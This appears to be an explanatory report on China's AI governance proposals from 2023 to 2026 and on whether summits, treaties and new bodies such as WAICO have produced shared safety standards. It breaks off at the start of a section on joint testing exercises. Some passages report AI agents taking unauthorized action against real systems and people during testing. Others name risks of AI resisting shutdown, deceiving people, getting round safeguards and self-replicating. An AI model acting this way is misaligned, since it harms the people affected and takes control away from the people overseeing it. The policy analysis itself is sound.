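# International cooperation on AI safety with China, and whether it has produced shared standards

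## What would count as a shared standard or a binding commitment on AI safety?

Since 2023 China has repeatedly called for governments to manage the risks of artificial intelligence together. It issued a statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. It has since made its case at the United Nations, at international AI safety summits, in talks with the United States and, from July 2026, through a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Other governments have joined some of these efforts and stayed out of others. Whether these efforts have produced shared standards depends largely on what counts as a standard, because officials use the word for anything from a sentence in a summit communiqué to a laboratory procedure.

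Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the rules in places that host no frontier developer, lists the dangers that worry governments: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behavior that resists correction or shutdown. The last is a form of what policymakers call loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and nobody can readily stop them. There is already some evidence of smaller accidents of this kind. In July 2026, two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorized action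 against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

The case for going beyond national rules is that a developer largely settles what a model can do when it trains the model, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Governments elsewhere have to deal with the result but can neither license nor tax the developer. A French-led declaration that Canada joined in November 2026 describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that calls for, among other things, an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. On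 1 December, several EU ministers also called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

Anton Leicht, a critic whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. He thinks other countries should focus instead on how people and companies deploy the models.

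### Content, force and origin

It helps to ask how precise an agreement is, how binding it is, and whether China's calls brought it about.

Shared standards vary in how exact their content is. The least exact is a general principle, such as that AI should be reliable. A common vocabulary is more exact, since parties that define "AI system" alike can at least tell whether they are arguing about the same thing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points to the definition written by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That definition isn't binding, but the EU's AI Act adopted it. A common test method is more exact still, because two laboratories can follow the same steps and compare their results. The most exact is a numerical threshold. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, treats a foundation model as a frontier model if its developer used more than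 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. Anyone with the training records can work out whether a model qualifies, although computing power is only a rough proxy for danger.

In the strict sense, a technical standard is a published specification of terms, methods or requirements that is exact enough for two parties to apply in the same way. A principle does not meet this definition, even if many governments endorse it.

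Commitments can be ranked separately by how binding they are: a political declaration, a voluntary standard, national law, a treaty, and a treaty with verification, meaning some way for one party to check that another is keeping its word. Lawyers often use just two categories. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes legislation and regulation as hard law, and standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles as soft law. The finer scale is useful because the categories overlap. Standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC are voluntary by default, but a legislature or regulator can give a voluntary standard legal weight. The EU did this in October 2026 with EN 18286, which covers how providers of high-risk AI systems manage quality. Providers don't have to use the standard, but those that do are legally presumed to meet the AI Act's quality-management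 requirements (law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026).

How precisely a rule is written is separate from whether it is binding. A voluntary standard can tell an engineer exactly what to do, and a treaty can oblige a state to do something that nobody has defined. The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues suggests that this mismatch is common. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions clustered in guidance and strategy documents, "where precision carries the least consequence". The sample excludes China and the United States, so it cannot show how the two main AI producers compare.

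The question of origin is harder to answer than the other two. An agreement that follows a Chinese proposal may not have been influenced by it, because other governments may already have been working on the same thing. Good evidence of influence would be Chinese wording that remains in the final text, a negotiation that China convened, or a participant's account of how China changed the outcome. Timing alone can't establish influence, though it can rule it out when the work began before the proposal.

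Standards can also spread without any agreement between governments. Whether EU rules spread this way is disputed. One view, which Schwab and colleagues review, is that they mostly won't, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. The opposing view is that signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and separate versions for each market would be costly. If so, developers in different countries could end up with the same practices.

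### One rule at four levels

Few governments would oppose a rule that AI models be tested before release to see whether they can help people make biological weapons. The wordings of this rule below are invented, including the numbers.

| Form | What the text might require | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| Principle in a declaration | Developers should test models for help with biological weapons before release. | Nobody has a legal duty, and each developer decides what a test is. |
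| Common test in a voluntary standard | Give the same laboratory-planning tasks to 100 novices, half with the model and half with only a search engine, and report both scores. | Developers who adopt the standard follow the same procedure. |
| Mutually recognised result | Each regulator accepts test reports from laboratories that the other has approved. | Regulators give up the right to demand a second test. |
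| Verified treaty duty | Each state shall prohibit release if the model doubles the novices' score, and shall let outside inspectors check. | States must legislate, and developers must open their doors. |

Under the principle, a developer could ask its model a dozen questions, find the answers harmless and truthfully report that it had tested the model. The text leaves open whether "release" includes models used only in-house, whether "help" must go beyond what a library offers, and whether testers should first switch off the model's safeguards. So two careful laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The common test removes most of this ambiguity, but a developer that dislikes the standard can ignore it.

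Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's tests or certificates as equal to its own. Each regulator has to trust the other's laboratories and believe that the model they tested is the one on sale. Both countries also have to require a test, since otherwise there is little to recognise, and this is rarely the case at present. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample with a binding duty on model developers to carry out evaluations, and almost every evaluation body they examined lacked the power to act on its findings.

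The verified duty is harder still. A good set of test questions is sensitive because it shows which steps in making a weapon are difficult. Developers guard their models as commercial secrets, and governments may come to guard them as military ones. An inspector would also need a way to confirm that the company deployed the same version it tested.

Other fields use lighter forms of checking. Parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, but the OECD cannot force them to comply. According to Infokava's *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026), the parties review one another, checking first whether the legislation meets the convention's standards and then whether cases reach court and lead to penalties. The reviewed country cannot block publication of the report. But outsiders can examine statutes and court cases much more easily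 than an unreleased model, so similar peer review for AI would probably be better at confirming that a country had a testing law than at judging whether a particular test was sound.

### How a declaration differs from a treaty

A political declaration is a text that governments endorse publicly and that creates no legal duty, though a government that disregards it may damage its reputation. The Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, is an example.

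Declarations can still contain specific commitments. The French-led text of November 2026 commits its supporters to work on a public repository of AI risk assessments in a standardised format, and on early warnings of serious cyber and "AI control" incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed it alongside governments, which suggests it is not a treaty, since treaties are made by states and international organisations. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology-law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Other texts promise less. A government could meet its commitment under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, also from November 2026, by holding a meeting, because the ministers only "committed to explore" collaboration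 in several areas.

A treaty binds states under international law, usually in stages. A state signs to indicate support, then ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, to consent to be bound. The treaty's duties begin once it enters into force. Even before then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio notes in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

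One can infer little about what an agreement covers from its legal form. WAICO, for example, rests on an intergovernmental agreement signed on 16 July 2026, but that doesn't establish whether its members have any obligations to each other on AI safety.

### The Council of Europe convention

The clearest example of a binding text on AI is a framework convention on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

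The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet binding in practice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait ends. The EU's ratification counts only toward the total of five. Even if the other four ratifications all came in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

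Mujib Jimoh, the international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a treaty but so far serves mostly as a signal. Ratification takes time in any country, but the delay may also be partly political. Once in force, the convention would set up a Conference of the Parties to interpret it and follow its implementation, and governments may be wary of a forum that could limit their freedom to act while competitors accept no similar limits.

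The duties are also loose. Article 16 obliges parties to adopt measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before first use. This is about the closest the treaty comes to the biological-weapons rule, and it leaves each party to decide what to test for, how to test, and which result should stop a release. The treaty never mentions weapons and focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, by barristers at Doughty Street Chambers in London, describes the treaty's language as largely encouragement rather than precisely drawn rights.

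The exemptions matter at least as much for frontier AI:

- National defence falls outside the convention altogether, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

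Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effectiveness, partly because they cover most private-sector activity. How much of that activity is exempt will depend on the party. The EU has declared that it will apply the obligations to companies through its AI Act, and Norway has also chosen to apply them, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Checking would be light everywhere, since each party must designate its own independent domestic body to oversee compliance and must report to the other parties within two years, then periodically. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and none gains a right to inspect another's laboratories.

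China is not part of the convention and cannot currently join it. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft the text may sign. The Council of Europe lists eleven such non-member states, and China is not one of them. No states from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations either, which weakens the convention's claim to represent the world. Other countries can be invited to join once the treaty is in force, but the parties must agree unanimously, so any one of them could keep China out.

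The Council of Europe says preparatory work began in 2019 and the drafting committee took over in 2022. China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, so its calls did not start this process either.

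## What has China proposed since 2023?

Between October 2023 and July 2026, China issued six main texts on how countries should govern AI together, and President Xi Jinping gave a speech on the subject. None of these is binding, even on China. Most of the texts are the Chinese government's own statements. Two came out of conferences in Shanghai, in 2024 and 2025, and use a collective "we", but neither lists signatories. The wording of the texts gives a fair idea of how close China has come to proposing common standards.

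### 2023 and 2024: principles and development aid

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). This was two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China also sent the text to the UN Secretary-General within a week of the announcement (China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

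The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, contains eleven suggestions. On safety, China proposed "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with different management for each level. It also asked developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. But it did not list the levels, describe a test or say who would run one, so a laboratory couldn't tell, for example, which level applied to a model that helps novices with biology. The European Commission had already proposed grading AI by risk in 2021, for the EU's AI Act. China also called for standards based on broad consensus, but did not specify what they should cover, and supported UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI.

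The Initiative calls for companies that sell AI abroad to obey the laws of the buyer's country, and for all countries to have equal rights to develop the technology, whatever their size or political system. It also objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It names no country, but the obvious target is the United States, which restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.

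Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, released the Shanghai Declaration in July 2024 at the World AI Conference, China's largest annual AI event, as TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024) reported. In some ways it is a step back from the Initiative. The safety part of the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) opens with data security and privacy. Like the Initiative, the Declaration calls for testing by risk level, but each country is to set up its own system "in light of their national conditions", which could produce many incompatible systems. The word "standards" occurs once, in a passage on manufacturing, logistics and mining. The useful addition is a promise to share practice in testing, assessment and certification with international organisations and professional institutes.

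In September 2024 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN meeting in New York. Most of the plan is about capacity-building, which means training, technology and infrastructure support that helps countries develop, use and govern AI. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) offered developing countries infrastructure, cooperation on developing AI models, language resources and courses. The plan followed up on a UN General Assembly resolution that China had promoted two months earlier.

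But the plan's short safety passage goes further than either earlier text. China supported "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks, standards and governance system" under the UN, and proposed that countries jointly assess the risks of AI research and applications. Interoperable frameworks would let a regulator use a result from one framework in another, which requires at least shared definitions and probably shared methods. China did not say which risks it wanted to assess first, or which part of the UN would do the work.

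Backer (2025), a legal scholar, reprints the plan in his commentary *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* and reads it as the outline of an international system with China at its core. He notes that the plan provides for cooperation between richer and poorer countries and among poorer ones, but does not mention cooperation among rich countries. This omission may be weaker evidence about safety than he suggests, because a plan for development aid would normally leave out rich countries as recipients, and China also declared itself ready to work with "all countries".

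### 2025: named institutions

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is the most technical of the Chinese texts. China published it at that year's World AI Conference, a few days after the White House released its own AI plan, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) by ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation that became WAICO a year later (Cao, 2025, *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance*).

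The eighth of the thirteen points in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is about standards. The plan is the first in this series of proposals to name the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, ISO and IEC as the bodies that should write them. China asked them to speed up technical standards in "security, industry and ethics". "Security" is probably too narrow a translation, because the Chinese word, *anquan*, also covers safety. China also asked for a unified system of standards for computing power and for joint standards on AI's use of energy and water. These infrastructure topics are the most concrete subjects it gave for any standard. Engineers could already start drafting a measure of water use per computation, for example, whereas the safety items are vaguer.

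There are more of them than before, however. China proposed:

- timely risk assessments, and management that varies by category and tier
- a system for testing and evaluating AI risks
- sharing of information about threats, and mechanisms for emergency response
- ways to trace AI services, to prevent misuse
- regular safety assessments of the AI that public bodies use.

In the plan, China also encouraged leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". This is the most demanding idea in any of the texts, because regulators would have to agree on what a good test is. But China presented the platforms as a form of support for developing countries, alongside joint laboratories and training. It did not propose that Chinese and American regulators accept each other's results on frontier models, where mutual recognition would matter most for safety.

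The *World AI Conference Recap* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, called the safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear. That seems right. In the 2025 plan, China dropped its 2023 demand that AI always remain under human control and used only the looser terms "controllable" and "controllability".

Two months later, China returned to development with its *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), released at a meeting on its Global Development Initiative. The World Internet Conference (2026) lists people's well-being, science and technology, industry, culture, and talent as the AI+ initiative's five areas, with none for safety.

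### July 2026: a speech and two more plans

Xi opened the World AI Conference in person on 17 July 2026, the day after governments signed the agreement founding WAICO. Risk was the second of four themes in his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

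In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called Xi's reference to "loss of control" his first known mention of that risk specific to AI. He had raised the danger in January, but about future technologies in general. The wording matters because Chinese officials have long asked for "controllable" AI, by which they can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, but "loss of control" is harder to read in those ways.

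Arcesati found another possible clue in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks". Inherent risks would come from the model itself, such as a tendency to behave unpredictably after training, and secondary risks would come from how people use it. But she thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry, as AI safety researchers do, about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what its developers intended. Xi did not define loss of control, and an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal pointed to a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment.

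It's also unclear who was supposed to build the warning systems. An international early-warning system needs a list of events to report, a deadline for reporting them and someone to receive the reports. Xi specified none of these, and his words could equally describe separate national systems. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China read the passage largely as a signal about domestic rules. She told DigiChina she expected more testing of Chinese models before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

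Xi asked countries to coordinate their "governance rules and technical standards" and to form a global framework by consensus "at an early date". He did not mention the ITU, ISO or IEC.

Chinese ministries issued two action plans at the same conference. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, led the one on AI cooperation and development. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives, on data, computing power, open-source software, applications, talent, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) adds that China will promote the "standardized application" of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The plan never mentions WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's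 Global South AI push* (2026) describes it as "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided the other plan, on AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the drafters worked within the framework of the UN's Global Digital Compact and asked countries to act "in light of their national conditions". The measures include ethical oversight throughout an AI system's life and controls that vary by the type and level of risk. The ministry also wants developers to share tools that explain a model's outputs, protect privacy or reduce bias. Such tools could help regulators in countries that have no large AI companies, though sharing them does not by itself create common requirements.

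China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also made a proposal on AI agents. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes a call for common identification methods, interfaces and communication rules for agents. This is standards work of the kind that lets one company's software exchange data with another's. The initiative includes safeguards, but its main purpose is to make agents from different countries work together.

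### The texts side by side

| Text | Common technical standards | Testing or grading of risk | Human control | Who makes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Standards by broad consensus, no subject given | Testing by risk level, no levels given | AI always under human control | UN discussions on a new institution |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Sharing of industrial standards | Testing by risk level, country by country | Human decision-making and supervision | A global mechanism, with the UN as main channel |
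| Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | Interoperable standards for risk assessment | Joint risk assessment | "Controllability" | The UN, with regard for developing countries' interests |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Work through ITU, ISO and IEC | Tiered management, a testing system, mutual recognition | "Controllability" | The UN as main channel, plus the standards bodies |
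| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Coordination of technical standards | Monitoring and early warning | Always under human control; measures against loss of control | A consensus framework, with an "important role" for the UN |
| AI cooperation and development plan, July 2026 | Joint development of rules and standards | Cooperation on safety governance | None in Xinhua's summary | Chinese ministries and partner countries, in line with UN calls |
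| AI ethics governance plan, July 2026 | None in Xinhua's summary | Categorised and tiered risk control | None in Xinhua's summary | Each country, within the UN's Global Digital Compact |

China's proposals have kept four themes throughout the period: national sovereignty, a central place for the UN, access for developing countries and opposition to technology restrictions. The wording changed slightly in 2026, when Xi spoke of protecting the uniqueness of each country's culture instead of using the word "sovereignty". He also asked countries to recognise the UN's "important role", which is weaker than the "main channel" of 2024 and 2025. One phrase in a speech is weak evidence of a change in policy, but he used it in the same week that China acquired an AI organisation of its own. On restrictions he was as firm as the Initiative had been. He opposed "overstretching the national security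 concept", which *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, Associated Press, 2026) treated as criticism of American curbs on sharing technology.

Respect for sovereignty also limits the kind of standard China can be asking for. Countries can adopt a voluntary ISO standard and keep their own laws, but accepting foreign test results or foreign inspectors would mean giving up some discretion. In its 2023 text, China called for consensus on governance "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and it has not since explained which differences countries would have to give up.

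China's language on safety became more exact, but not steadily. It was most precise about standards in 2025, when it named the bodies that should write them, and less precise in 2026. Its wording on human control was clear in 2023, vaguer in 2024 and 2025, and clearest in 2026. China's position on open-source AI also became more careful. In 2023 it wanted AI technologies made available to the public under open-source terms. By 2025 it was asking for the open flow of "non-sensitive" resources and for safety guidelines for open-source communities.

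China was already calling for monitoring, warning and human control before it launched the Initiative, three years before Xi's 2026 speech. In July 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world needed risk warning and response mechanisms, and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his remarks in a collection of favourable statements compiled by MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants international limits on advanced AI. The bigger change is in who raises safety and how prominently. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, recalled that safety used to come at the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks, or got a brief mention alongside other governance topics.

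### Which proposals can anyone check?

The clearest commitments are three pledges that Xi made in the 2026 speech, with five years to carry them out:

- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for people from developing countries.
- AI application cooperation centres with six blocs: the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN in Southeast Asia, CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a Eurasian security and economic bloc).
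- Access for 30 countries to MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system.

Outsiders should be able to count all of these by July 2031. Some of the numbers are modest, since a thousand training places a year, spread evenly over some 130 developing countries, is fewer than ten each. China's weather service had already unveiled MAZU at the previous year's conference, as Cao reported. Xi did not say how long a course must last or what a centre must do, which leaves some room for argument about what counts.

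All three pledges concern capacity-building. The training could cover AI safety, and a country whose officials understand model testing is better able to help set standards. But China could keep all three pledges without agreeing with anyone on tests, thresholds or reporting rules.

The same was true of the only dated pledge in the earlier texts, which was to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. China and the UN Secretariat held the first workshop in Shanghai before Wang announced the plan, and nearly 40 countries took part. Another took place at East China Normal University in October 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). Wang had also proposed a group of friends on capacity-building, an informal caucus of UN members. China later set one up with Zambia, Ma told an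 audience in Beijing (*Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu*).

The safety proposals contain much less that can be checked. The Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration name no standard and set no deadline, and the only body they point to is the UN as a whole. Xinhua's accounts of the two 2026 plans mention no deadline or specific standard either, although the industry ministry did take responsibility for advancing the ethics plan. The 2025 plan is an exception because it supported the "early operation" of two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and anyone can check whether those now exist. It is harder to judge whether China's request to ITU, ISO and IEC has been met. All three were already publishing standards on AI or related technology, and China gave neither a title nor a date, so almost any new document from them would satisfy the request.

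## What did China sign at the AI safety summits, and what followed?

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. China endorsed the main declaration at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but none of the texts agreed in Seoul, where governments went furthest on testing and risk thresholds. It also did not join a smaller agreement on testing at Bletchley.

| Text | China | US | UK | On testing | On risk thresholds |
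|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers responsible for safety testing; better metrics and tools | None |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Outside testing before and after release; work towards shared methods and standards | None |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | A network of institutes, with joint evaluations "where appropriate" | None |
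| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Shared datasets and testing guidelines | Proposals to be ready before Paris |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | No | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | None |

### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain announced the first summit in June 2023, four months before China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, so the Initiative can't have prompted it. The government focused the summit on severe risks from the most capable models and invited China over the objections of former prime minister Liz Truss. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that a substantive conversation about AI needed the leading AI nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*. The newspaper called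 the resulting deal the first international agreement that both China and the United States had signed since a 2018 deal on Arctic fishing.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China, and the EU as participants. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". China endorsed this text almost three years before Xi's first known mention of loss of control.

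The declaration gives developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing. It doesn't describe a test or specify what result should delay a release, and it lets countries classify risks according to "national circumstances". In his speech, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the Initiative's line that countries of every size have equal rights to develop AI, which is not in the declaration. The passages on national circumstances and on help for developing countries suited China, but India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also attended, and it isn't clear who asked for those passages.

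The more practical agreement came on the second day, from a smaller group. The AIM Network's *Foolish Exclusions* recalls that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions, which "like-minded countries" would hold. Ten countries and the EU took part in the session on testing, along with ten AI companies, none of them Chinese. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. They also planned to work towards shared testing methods and to develop "in due course shared standards".

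Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the same day, and the United States announced its own at the summit. But the testing statement gave neither institute a right to see a model, and access still seems to depend on the developer. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham was asked about it in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

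### Seoul, May 2024

Governments agreed on three texts in Seoul, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all of them. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed both the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed all three texts, but China did not endorse any of them.

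The ministers' statement is the most exact of the summit texts. It describes two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks:

- giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or replicating without permission.

The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the levels at which the risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris. This was only a plan to write a standard. To set a threshold, they would have had to decide, for instance, how much help counts as "meaningful".

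The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended the Seoul summit and that China joined the ministers' discussions on safety. It doesn't explain why China did not sign. The leaders' declaration promises to "protect and promote democratic values", which would probably have been enough to stop China from signing it, but the ministers' statement has no such phrase. China's absence from the ministers' list may not have been a protest, since Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and are missing from the list too.

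The Paris statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the proposals for them. The work of setting thresholds passed largely to the sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

### Paris and New Delhi: from catastrophe to access

At the AI Action Summit in Paris, China signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. This was almost the reverse of who signed in Seoul. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories.

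Little of the statement is about safety, so China's signature and Britain's refusal do not show that China had become more committed to AI safety than Britain. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second of the statement's six priorities, and the rest of the list deals with access, innovation, jobs, the environment and international coordination. One short paragraph praises the earlier summits for their work on safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the British government said it had concerns about national security and "global governance". A spokesperson complained that the statement did not deal adequately with the harder security questions. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the refusal could be read as a willingness to defend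 the Bletchley legacy.

The United States objected for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and CSIS reported that the United States disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity.

A year later all three countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. It had 88 supporters at first and 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has seven themes, including economic growth, science, skills and wider access to computing and other AI resources. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and recognises a Trusted AI Commons, a platform that gathers tools, benchmarks and good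 practice for anyone to adapt. Laboratories using the platform could still run different tests. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

Part of the change came from the hosts. Britain had focused its summit on severe risks, whereas France used its own to attract more than €109 billion in promised investment. Many people went to New Delhi hoping for a plan to keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The number of governments involved had also tripled since Bletchley. Most have no frontier developer to regulate, so access to the technology is a more immediate problem for them.

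Attitudes had also changed in the two leading AI countries. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI safety order within hours of taking office in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that made China look like a serious competitor and increased its leaders' enthusiasm for rapid development. Singer, Elmgren and Guest noted in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (2025) that when France and India announced safety institutes that January, neither raised the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

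The new agenda suited China, whose proposals had emphasised access and development from the start. The Paris statement shows some sign of Chinese input, because it lists the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next milestones for AI. But it also lists events in Rwanda and Thailand, so this may just have been a courtesy to upcoming hosts. The New Delhi text includes the phrase "respecting national sovereignty", a favourite Chinese theme, but India and the Trump administration have their own reasons to like it. It is hard to credit China with the change, since the hosts wanted it and the United States, for different reasons, did little to resist it.

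### The network of AI safety institutes

Work on common tests continued outside the summit declarations. In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, the ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They intended to make their technical methods compatible and promote international standards, and said they might share information about models, track incidents and build evaluations together. The commitment was political, and the annex adds "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to its provisions on sharing model information and on evaluations.

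The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The signatories of the Seoul annex had included Germany and Italy but not Kenya.

Members have run three joint testing exercises:

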